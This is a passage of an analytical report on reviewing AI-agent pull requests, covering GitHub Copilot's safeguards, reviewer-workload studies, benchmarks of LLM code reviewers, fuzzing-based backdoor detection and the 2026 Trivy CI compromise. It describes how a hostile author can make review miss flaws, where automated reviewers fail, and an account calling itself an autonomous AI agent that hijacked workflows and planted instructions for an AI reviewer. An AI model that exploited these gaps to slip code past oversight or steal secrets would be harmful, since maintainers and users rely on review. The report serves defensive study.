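The largest gap in these experiments is that they did not test flaws designed to escape review. The researchers planted common types of flaw, wrote them to resemble accidents, and wanted a reasonable reviewer to be able to find them. An author who wants a flaw to pass may choose one that reviewers tend to overlook, so the lowest catch rate matters more than the average. In the 2021 experiment, the average catch rate across both flaws was 45%, but reviewers caught one of them only 21% of the time. In the 2022 experiment, the lower rate was 3%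 among reviewers who had no reason to think about security.

In the "hypocrite commits" experiment, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel. The maintainers accepted none of the three patches with real bugs, but according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they did not always reject them because of the bug. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the maintainers' 2021 audit of 435 contributions linked to the university found 349 correct, 39 in need of fixing and 25 already fixed.

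Deliberate harm can also be easier to notice than an accident. A patch that contacts an unknown server or changes the release process has to include code that looks out of place in a small fix. The low catch rates apply most directly to an author who needs only a subtle weakness, since a missing range check looks the same whether someone forgot it or left it out on purpose. A reviewer who notices that the check is missing can reject the patch without knowing which it was.

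## How agent-written pull requests are reviewed on GitHub

GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source code and sells an agent, Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent). A developer assigns it a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and it works on GitHub's servers and proposes a change in a pull request. GitHub restricts what this agent may do, and researchers have studied the outcomes of thousands of pull requests from Copilot and its competitors.

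### From task to merge

Only people who can already change a repository may give the agent work there. GitHub's *Application card* describes the agent as running on a temporary machine behind a firewall, with access to one repository and none of the secrets that the project's CI uses. These limits reduce the damage the agent can do while it works. An outsider may have written the bug report that a developer assigns to the agent, so GitHub strips hidden characters from bug reports and comments, though visible instructions still reach the agent.

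The agent may push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of an existing pull request where a developer has asked for its help. It cannot push to the main branch, so everything it writes has to go through a merge to get there, which helps review cover all of its code.

Before it finishes, the agent runs several automatic checks to detect problems. A GitHub program called CodeQL searches the new code for known kinds of vulnerability, and other tools look for leaked passwords and for libraries with known problems. Copilot code review, a separate product, uses a language model to comment on the changes. The agent tries to fix whatever these checks find. Administrators can turn the checks off. In June 2026, GitHub extended the security scans to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

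Once the pull request is open, GitHub holds back the project's workflows, the scripts that its CI runs, until someone with write access clicks a button to start them. GitHub asks that person to look closely at any change to the workflow files. This also helps review cover code that runs with privilege, since a test workflow can have access to secrets. The person who assigned the task already has write access and can start the workflows, so this check need not be independent.

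If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that the rule is meant to ensure "an independent review before merge". Without it, a developer could have the agent write a change and then approve it without anyone else reviewing it.

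Finally, a person has to merge the change, because GitHub bars the agent from merging pull requests. The agent cannot approve them either, according to an unofficial copy of a GitHub help page, *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2026). These limits support coverage and independence.

The agent signs its commits, so a reviewer can confirm that they came from the agent and that nobody altered them afterwards. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists unsigned commits as a limitation, but GitHub's own documentation is probably more current because GitHub runs the agent. The signature covers only the source code, not the program built from it.

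### Running the tests without a click

In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off the approval required before Actions workflows run for Copilot coding agent. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the approval protects against security risks but delays learning whether the agent's work passes the tests, and that some teams may want faster results "despite the risks". The approval remains the default, and GitHub warns administrators that without it, unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

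Running workflows without approval is reasonable for a project whose workflows hold no secrets and cannot change anything, because a bad patch could then do little more than waste computing time. But the setting that removes approval applies to a whole repository, and a colleague may add a secret to a workflow months after an administrator has turned approval off. The agent can also run tests on its own temporary machine, so teams gain most from the setting when their tests need something that machine lacks, which may be a password the approval was protecting.

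How much protection approval gives depends on whether people read the code first. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about the requests that coding agents make while they work, such as running a command or changing a deployment setting. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

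Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were, if anything, less careful. Seventy per cent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who inspected the changed lines approved several of the riskier actions less casually. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and did not ask specifically about GitHub's button. Still, it gives little reason to assume that a careful code reviewer will read a patch before letting its tests run.

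### What happened to agents' pull requests

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in popular public repositories, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. Two researchers read the 2,598 whose titles or descriptions contained security terms and confirmed 1,293 as security-related, about 4% of all the pull requests. These were meant to improve security, for example by adding a login check or fixing a vulnerability, so the study shows how reviewers treated agents' security work, not how often they caught flaws in it.

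Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related changes that had been settled and 77.3% of the others. The median security-related change took 3.9 hours to settle, compared with about seven minutes for the rest. Security-related changes received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers examined the security-related changes more closely.

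Much of the difference in merge rates comes from size, which the researchers measured by the length of the description. Maintainers merged around 85% of changes with short or medium descriptions, with almost no difference between security-related changes and others. Among changes with long descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security-related changes and 60.2% of others. Three-quarters of the security-related changes had long descriptions. With the same mix of lengths, about 66% of the other changes would have been merged. Length therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 16 percentage points between the two merge rates, and the remaining five or so might reflect extra caution about security.

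Reviewers settled changes to security settings and compliance files fastest, in a median of 52 minutes, compared with ten hours for new security features. Many of these faster changes were probably small, but a one-line change to a setting can grant as much access as a new feature, so deciding quickly can be unsafe.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the same collection of agents' pull requests and adds 4,027 written by people in some of the same repositories. In the table below, the change sizes and revert rates (how often changes were undone after merging) come from Kraishan. The merge rates and times, including those for 634 security-related changes by people, come from Siddiq and colleagues.

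| Author | Median lines changed | Security-related changes merged | Median time to settle them | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 86.6% | 4 minutes | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 96 | 76.5% | 1.1 hours | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 58.6% | 5.1 hours | 10.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 52.1% | 23.8 hours | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 76 | 49.6% | 18.3 hours | 12.5% |
| People | 52 | 79.2% | 7.0 hours | 11.5% |

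The agents differed more from one another than they did, as a group, from people. Developers chose which agent to use for each task and may have given Codex simpler ones, so these differences don't show that Codex is the safest author. The median description of its security-related changes was 42 words long, compared with 421 for Claude Code. A change merged in four minutes may still have been read, because a developer who runs Codex can read its work before opening the pull request.

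Kraishan also found that Copilot's pull requests drew an average of 3.6 human reviews, the most of any agent. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the others, perhaps because they were much larger. But the review records cover only 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests and 5.4% of Codex's, so these figures are weak evidence of typical practice. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed pull requests from the same source in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* and found that most of those written by AI received no review. AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place, and people often took part by telling an agent what to change instead of judging the code themselves.

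Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that suggest eight classes of vulnerability. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Agents left passwords in the code less often (0.9% compared with 2.2%), and no class was significantly more common in their work. Claude Code was an exception among the agents, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, though its much larger changes gave the search more lines to match. The search matches only text that is present, so it would miss the absence of a necessary check, as with the unchecked number that most reviewers overlooked in the 2021 experiment. The results are therefore mildly reassuring about familiar mistakes but provide almost no evidence about subtle or deliberate ones.

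### More changes than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

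AI accounted for only part of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted the tools with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout this period, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

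These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it was handling about 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but people could not keep pace with the growth. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

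Automated reviewers may not save people much work, and may even add to it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared projects that adopted Copilot's reviewer with projects that had no such tool. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each. Bots also submitted more and larger pull requests.

Yet the company that He and colleagues studied reverted a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reviewers had previously been stopping many obvious faults, thinner review should have led to more reverts. The finding is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim.

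Reverts measure the faults that somebody noticed. Suppose a share *f* of merged changes has a serious fault, someone notices it during the study with probability *d*, and the team then reverts the change instead of repairing it with probability *r*. The share reverted for such faults is *f* × *d* × *r*. If 2% of changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, they notice faults in 1% of changes. If 4% are faulty and people notice a quarter, the figure is still 1%, but unnoticed faults remain in 3% of changes instead of 1%. People could easily notice a smaller share of faults when they read less, because they also understand less of the code they maintain. An author who hides a backdoor tries to bring *d* close to zero, so a successful backdoor would leave the revert rate unchanged.

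Kraishan's revert rates could also include reverts of someone else's changes, because the study looked for commits described as reverts that touched the most-changed file of each pull request within 90 days. This method would also miss faulty code that a developer rewrote without describing the commit as a revert.

### Review at AI companies

Companies that build AI systems also use agents on their own code, some of which is public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained evidence that AI was used to write code. This is a minimum, because a developer can paste in an agent's work without leaving a trace. The share may be very different in the companies' private code, which includes much of what they use to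 train and run their models.

At these organisations, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. This gap disappears in figures weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", people who direct many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Others had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were common, so agents do not explain all of the shortfall. Review comments per thousand lines also fell by about half, both for code written with AI and for code written without it.

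GitHub, which both sells agents and hosts their work, tells customers that Copilot's pull requests "deserve the same thorough review as any contribution". The public record suggests that many organisations, including AI developers, do not review their most productive contributors' pull requests that thoroughly.

### Merging without a human reviewer

GitHub has nevertheless made it possible to merge pull requests without human approval. In August 2026, it extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent (GitHub, 2026). The following month, it announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A new commit cancels the approval, so the approval applies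 only to the code Copilot reviewed. But with the option on, a change to a repository that requires one approval could reach the main branch without a second person reading it.

He and colleagues support a limited form of this, advising companies to decide in advance which pull requests may be approved without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. In their data, half of the company's pull requests received an approval without a comment, and some of those approvals probably involved little reading. Dropping human review for low-risk changes would leave more time for the rest.

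In the 2022 review experiment, the security instruction raised the share of reviewers who found the logged password from 3% to 46%. At those rates, a team that reviewed a random 7% of its changes with the instruction would catch as many such flaws as one that reviewed every change without it. For the weak password algorithm, which uninstructed reviewers found more often, the figure is about 35%. Choosing the riskiest changes should work better than choosing at random, provided that the author cannot make a dangerous change look routine.

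GitHub lets administrators accept a review by Copilot in place of a required human approval. That option is hard to reconcile with GitHub's own documentation, which tells customers to use the reviewer "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them". GitHub also warns there that the reviewer may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may report problems that don't exist.

Lack of independence is a more serious objection when Copilot reviews its own agent's work. By default, the agent has already shown its code to Copilot code review and tried to fix the problems found. If the same product then approves the pull request, it is likely to miss the same problems it missed the first time. GitHub did not mention an exception for its own agent's pull requests in its announcement, so administrators who turn the option on would be wise to require a person's approval for them.

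An approval without a comment may still be useful. The reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say, and nobody has measured how many faults such approvals stop. Reading the code also teaches people how it works, which helps them notice faults later. If a company drops human review and reverts don't rise, its staff may have become less able to notice the faults that lead to reverts.

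Automatic approval still seems defensible if it covers only files that cannot affect anything privileged and people check a random sample. Listing those files is difficult. Some coding agents take instructions from text files in the repository, so the list cannot simply include all documentation. GitHub advises customers to require approval from designated owners for changes to the files that configure Copilot, and a company would have to keep all files that configure or instruct coding agents off the list.

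## Tests of automated code reviewers

When a repository accepts Copilot's approval in place of a person's, code can be merged with only a language model's approval. Whether that is safe depends on how many faults such reviewers find and how often they object to good code. Most published tests use ordinary bugs, but one from July 2026 uses backdoors.

An automated reviewer usually receives the changed lines and the pull request's title and description, and often a copy of the whole repository to search. It returns comments, each describing a suspected fault and where it is.

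### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of faulty changes in which the reviewer finds the fault. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, which depends on how common faults are as well as on the reviewer. Precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of changes that are faulty, *r* is recall and *f* is the false alarm rate.

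Suppose 10 of 100,000 changes contain a backdoor, and a reviewer has 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags nine backdoors and about 1,000 harmless changes, so its precision is just under 1%. Perfect recall would catch only one more backdoor. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to about 8%. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the lower rate would cut checking time from about 250 hours to 27.

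### Bugs from real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked whether AI could both write and review code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 public repositories. Half were bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out and the code's author had fixed before merging. The other half were bugs that people had reported and fixed later. For these, the test was the earlier pull request that had last changed the faulty lines. The researchers used language models to filter out items that were not bugs, then checked a sample of 40 by hand and found that 37 were concrete faults a reviewer could have detected. They also built 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company.

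Each reviewer received the repository as it stood at the time, along with the change and its description, but wasn't told that there was a bug. It ranked its findings by severity. Three language models then voted on whether any of the first five findings described the known bug, and in a sample their verdicts closely matched the researchers'. The table shows the recall of seven of the ten models on the public repositories.

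| Model | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% overall, and each review cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Companies have released stronger models since, so current models probably catch more.

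The last column better shows what a machine adds, because human reviewers had let those bugs through. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. But people found every bug in the first half by definition, so this figure is the average of 100% and 64.2%. Like revert rates, the collection covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it would leave out a successful backdoor.

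Recall was as much as 25.5 percentage points lower on the private repositories than on the public ones. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public ones, and the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible there. Reviewers also did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on pull requests meant to fix another bug. They did better on severe bugs than on minor ones.

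The six large models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and rarely ran code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described the code as doing what its author intended. A reviewer that relies on the author's account in this way is not independent of the author, even if a different company made the reviewer.

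Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports review without people only for "narrowly scoped, low-consequence" pull requests, and they want an accountable person to make the final decision on anything consequential. They recommend more human attention for large and mixed changes and for questions of long-term maintenance, where people outperformed the agents. They also advise testing reviewers on bugs from a team's own repositories and repeating the tests as models change. This is sensible advice for catching honest mistakes, but if the code's author may be hostile, the size of a change is a poor guide to how much human review it needs.

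Every task contained a bug, so the benchmark gives no false alarm rate. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per change, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't match the task's bug were valid. A gate that blocked every change with a finding would probably block most changes, so a team has to decide which findings should block a change.

Older models raised many false alarms. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 164 correct solutions to short programming exercises, and it accepted only 42% of them. Today's models are much better, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more. Yang and colleagues found that asking for more comprehensive reviews raised Opus 4.8's recall by almost six points. Their test included no correct code changes, so it could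 not measure how many extra false alarms came with that gain.

### Two tests with lower results

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best reviewers found only about a third of known defects. The study tested four models on 174 pull requests that had introduced bugs into open-source Python projects. Each model reviewed the changed lines either in a single pass or with repeated rounds of self-criticism. The repeated rounds improved every model's recall.

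Much of the difference from the 71.9% above seems to come from the models and the choice of bugs. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini. It found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 when allowed to criticise its own work. In the larger study, it found 33.4% of the bugs that people had discovered after the code was merged. Those bugs are the closer comparison because the defects in CR-Bench-v2 also came from problems reported later. The projects and tools differed, so the similar results may be partly luck, but they suggest that the lower headline figure does not contradict the higher one.

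The study also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by how useful its comments seemed would badly overestimate how many defects it caught.

Pereira and colleagues list several limits. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 63 of the 174 cases. Each case had one labelled defect, so finding another did not raise a reviewer's detection rate. A language model chose which defects a reviewer could reasonably detect and wrote the reference comments. The three models that judged the results agreed on which systems were better but not on the exact rates. Pereira and colleagues recommend using review agents to assist people, not to decide what gets merged.

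Finding a fault improves the code only if someone acts on the comment. Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, tested the whole sequence on 12 old GitHub issues. One company's model wrote a patch, another company's model reviewed it, and the first model decided which comments to accept. Hidden tests checked the patch before and after review. Of 48 planned runs, 40 finished, and review changed the result in none of them. Four patches passed both times and 36 failed both times.

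This is weak evidence that such reviews don't help. In nine of the 12 tasks, the models received only the issue's title, and none of the 30 completed runs on those tasks passed. The reviewer may have had no way to know what the tests required. The models had a fuller description for only six of the failing patches. Even if those six were independent, rescuing none of them would be compatible with a true rescue rate of up to 39%. Shakhabov adds that the models had seen the tasks in earlier trials, that the reviewer got a single turn without tools, and that the tests could miss useful improvements. The model that wrote each patch also made the final decision on it, so the reviewer could not block a patch.

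### Looking for backdoors by running the code

The bugs in these studies were accidental. Research on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they work against their operators, has tested reviewers on flaws planted by models. It found detection useful but incomplete. Another approach is to look for a backdoor's effects when the program runs.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that does this by fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on many varied inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Some projects already fuzz each commit for about ten minutes to find crashes. A backdoor can work without causing a crash, so Lily records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

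For each input, Lily records which types of system call occur together. It raises an alarm only if the new version never produces that combination on inputs saved from earlier rounds and the old version doesn't produce it on the same input. If an update changes how the program handles ordinary inputs, the new combination also appears on the saved inputs, so Lily treats it as normal. Lily can still detect a backdoor because only a secret input triggers it. Using either condition alone would have caused false alarms in at least 10% of runs on safe commits.

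The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, running it 20 times on each change because fuzzing depends partly on chance.

| Changes | Runs | Alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 backdoored commits | 260 | 233 | 90% detected |
| 50 backdoored releases | 1,000 | 828 | 83% detected |
| 432 safe commits | 8,640 | 17 | 0.2% false alarms |
| 50 safe releases | 1,000 | 43 | 4.3% false alarms |

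Lily caught every backdoor in at least one of the 20 runs, but a project would normally run it once per change. For the hardest program in each group, a single run caught the backdoored commit 65% of the time and the backdoored releases 39% of the time. The audio library libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases, because Lily flagged two of its safe releases in every run. For the other 12 programs, the false alarm rate was about 0.3%.

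Backdoors are so rare that even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on commits is high. Half of Lily's alarms would be real only if about one commit in 450 contained a backdoor. If one in 100,000 did, about one alarm in 220 would be real.

Short reports make false alarms more bearable. When Lily flagged a backdoored release, it also marked the changed lines that led to the suspicious behaviour. The releases differed from their predecessors by between about 1,600 and 2.1 million lines, and Lily reduced this to an average of 12 or fewer for every program. Every report included lines that revealed the backdoor. In a compromised 2011 release of the file server vsFTPd, for example, Lily narrowed 1,407 lines to seven. A maintainer can read seven lines carefully, so a false alarm of that length should take minutes to check instead of days.

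The detection rates may not carry over to new attacks. Only three of the 13 backdoors came from real incidents, and Kokkonis and colleagues had introduced the benchmark themselves. Lily also needs a fuzzing setup that reaches the changed code, and immature setups explain much of the weaker performance on old releases. Lily looks for hidden functions, so it does not replace a search for ordinary vulnerabilities.

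Still, Lily does not rely on the author's comments or description, which misled the language models in the Selenium task. But it has to run the change before anyone has approved it, so it should run on a machine that holds no secrets.

### How machine reviews affect people

Many teams give an automated review to a person who makes the final decision. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how reading the automated comments first affects that person's review. They asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review small programs with planted problems, and analysed 72 reviews. In a third of these, the developer had no earlier review to read. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4. In the rest, the developer started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automated.

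Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept most of its points and tended to comment on the same lines. They found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers working without it, even though GPT-4 had identified an average of 42%. They reported more minor issues but not a greater number of severe ones, and they saved no time. Developers working without the review varied more in where they looked, so several of them together would have covered more of the code.

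The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. The published statistical model implies that GPT-4's help left the odds of finding a planted problem unchanged, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about twice the odds. Most of the planted problems concerned clarity and structure rather than security.

The result also depended on a model that is now old. When the supplied review listed every planted problem, developers usually kept them all. A stronger reviewer should therefore lead people to report more of the severe faults, because they will pass on what it finds. It may not help with the faults it misses. The 82.1% that Yang and colleagues calculate for people and Opus 5 together assumes that people search as thoroughly as they did without the agent. If they check only the code it flags, the pair will catch little more than the agent's 71.9%.

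Newer research has measured the models more than the people using them, but *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools with developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. The developers generally preferred getting the AI's review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own comments. That order takes more effort, but it keeps the person's search for problems separate from the tool's.

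### When author and reviewer are the same model

Two reviews by the same model may miss the same errors. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed them in fresh sessions, as did models from OpenAI and Google.

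Two reviews by the original model together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. When different models wrote the two reviews, both reviews caught 37% to 46% of the errors that at least one caught, compared with 52.2% when the same model wrote both. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of the original model's reviews were also incomplete, which makes the comparison less certain.

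Yang and colleagues found no advantage from mixing models. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the bugs, averaged across the two halves of the collection. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and combining reviews by three different models raised it to 59.8%. An agent merged the findings in each case and may have discarded some good ones, but using a reviewer from a different company doesn't guarantee much independence. Song cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

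Repeating a review helps least when the model makes a consistent mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude reviewed functions written by a model of the same family. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. In all five runs, Claude objected to an assumption about sorting but declared the function correct. In an extended test with four models from three families, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the subject and the family. Changing the reviewer can therefore matter a great deal for some faults, but five functions per experiment are too few to say how often.

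A model may also overrate its own work. Language models tend to favour text they generated themselves, according to 2024 research by Panickssery and colleagues that Song cites. That preference would be a problem when a model reviews its own patch.

A common remedy is to review the code in a fresh session, where the reviewer doesn't see the reasoning that produced it. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a benefit, but after Song excluded one run with doubtful records, the difference was small and no longer statistically significant. Teams should therefore not count a review by the agent's own model in a new session as a second opinion. A stronger model is a better choice, and a check that runs the code or starts from the developer's original request is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

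## Trivy and GitHub Actions: code that runs before review

Running a code change can expose faults that a reader misses, but continuous integration (CI) usually runs it before anyone has approved it, sometimes on a machine that holds secret keys. In February 2026, attackers exploited this in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, to steal a key from Trivy, a widely used scanner for known software vulnerabilities. About three weeks later, an attacker with access to Trivy's release system sent malicious versions to its users.

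### Two ways to start a test

A trigger is an event that starts a workflow, such as someone opening a pull request. A contributor without write access to a repository proposes changes from a fork, a personal copy they can edit. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes two triggers for these proposals, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`.

Under `pull_request`, the machine runs the project as it would look after the merge, including any changes the stranger made to the workflow, so the stranger controls everything that runs. GitHub makes this safe by withholding the project's secrets and supplying a token (a key for acting on GitHub) that allows reading the repository but not changing it.

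These limits also ruled out some harmless tasks. A job that can only read cannot label a pull request or comment on it, and GitHub (2021) gave this as its reason for adding `pull_request_target`. With that trigger, a stranger's pull request can start the job, but GitHub takes both the workflow and the code from the project's default branch, usually the main one. Only people with write access can change that branch, so GitHub gives the job the project's secrets and a token that can write.

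The protection disappears if the project's workflow then fetches and runs the stranger's code. GitHub gives the example of a developer whose tests need access to a private store of software packages. The tests would fail under `pull_request`, so the developer switches to `pull_request_target` and has the job fetch the code from the pull request instead of the main branch. Fetching the code doesn't run it, but the next step builds or tests it, and a build script from the fork then runs with the project's secrets and write token. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", after hackers' slang for taking control of a computer. Like Tymshare's compiler in Hardy's story, the job carries out one party's instructions with another party's authority.

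If a project tests every stranger's pull request in a privileged job before review, a stranger only has to open one to run code with access to the project's secrets. Suppose a share *c* of malicious changes wait for review before running with secrets, and reviewers catch a share *r* of those. Review then protects the secrets from *c* × *r* of all malicious changes. In this project *c* = 0, so review protects the secrets from none of them, even if reviewers catch every malicious change they see.

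GitHub tells developers who fetch a stranger's code in a privileged job to treat it as data and never execute it. This is hard because installing a project's dependencies or loading its configuration can also run code. A safer design uses one job to test the stranger's code without secrets and a separate privileged job to read only the results. The privileged job must treat those results as untrusted too, because the stranger's code may have written them.

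There is demand for privileged tests, however. GitHub's documentation now says that `pull_request_target` exists for workflows that need a fork's code "with elevated trust", and gives test coverage reports as an example. Producing such a report normally means running the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the advice never to execute the code.

### Seven projects in February

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for unsafe workflows and opened at least 12 pull requests. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) describes attacks on seven projects. Sharma's employer, StepSecurity, sells protection for CI machines, but much of the evidence comes from the projects' own public logs.

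| Project | What started the workflow | Where the attacker put the malicious text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Pull request | A quality-check script | Code ran, and the attacker stole a token that could write |
| Akri | Comment | A version-numbering script | Code ran |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Comment | The name of a branch | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Comment | The names of files | Code probably ran |
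| Ambient Code platform | Pull request | Instructions for an AI reviewer | The AI reviewer refused |
| Trivy | Pull request | A build step | The attacker stole a token and took over the repository |
| RustPython | Pull request | The name of a branch | Part of the attack ran, then failed |

Sharma variously counts at least four, five and at least six successful intrusions. The table lists three certain cases and two probable ones, Microsoft and Datadog, which together make five. For the probable cases, Sharma infers that the code ran, partly from unexplained pauses of more than two minutes in the logs. The sixth would have to be RustPython, where the machine began to carry out the attacker's instructions but hit an error before downloading anything. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) lists an eighth target, another Datadog repository.

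In the Microsoft case, the pull request changed a single character in a settings file, so a reviewer who read the changed lines would have seen nothing dangerous. The attack was in the branch's name, which the workflow pasted into a command. A workflow that treats a name or title as part of a command can give a stranger the project's privilege even if it never fetches the stranger's code, so a gate has to cover that text as well as the code.

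The account's profile called it an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Sharma accepts this description. BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, an AI agent program, but does not explain how it knows. The autonomy is therefore the account's own claim, and its behaviour is consistent with that claim but does not prove it. For example, it made six attempts against awesome-go in 18 hours, and the first four failed for technical reasons. A persistent person could have done the same, with or without an agent's help. The affected workflows would have run the code regardless of who wrote it.

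### From a stolen token to malicious releases

According to BoostSecurity, another account, MegaGame10418, opened a pull request on Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw began its main campaign, and closed it 61 seconds later. BoostSecurity thinks the attacker most likely received the token within the next nine minutes. Even a reviewer who opened the pull request immediately would have had little time to read it, and rejecting it would not have recovered the token.

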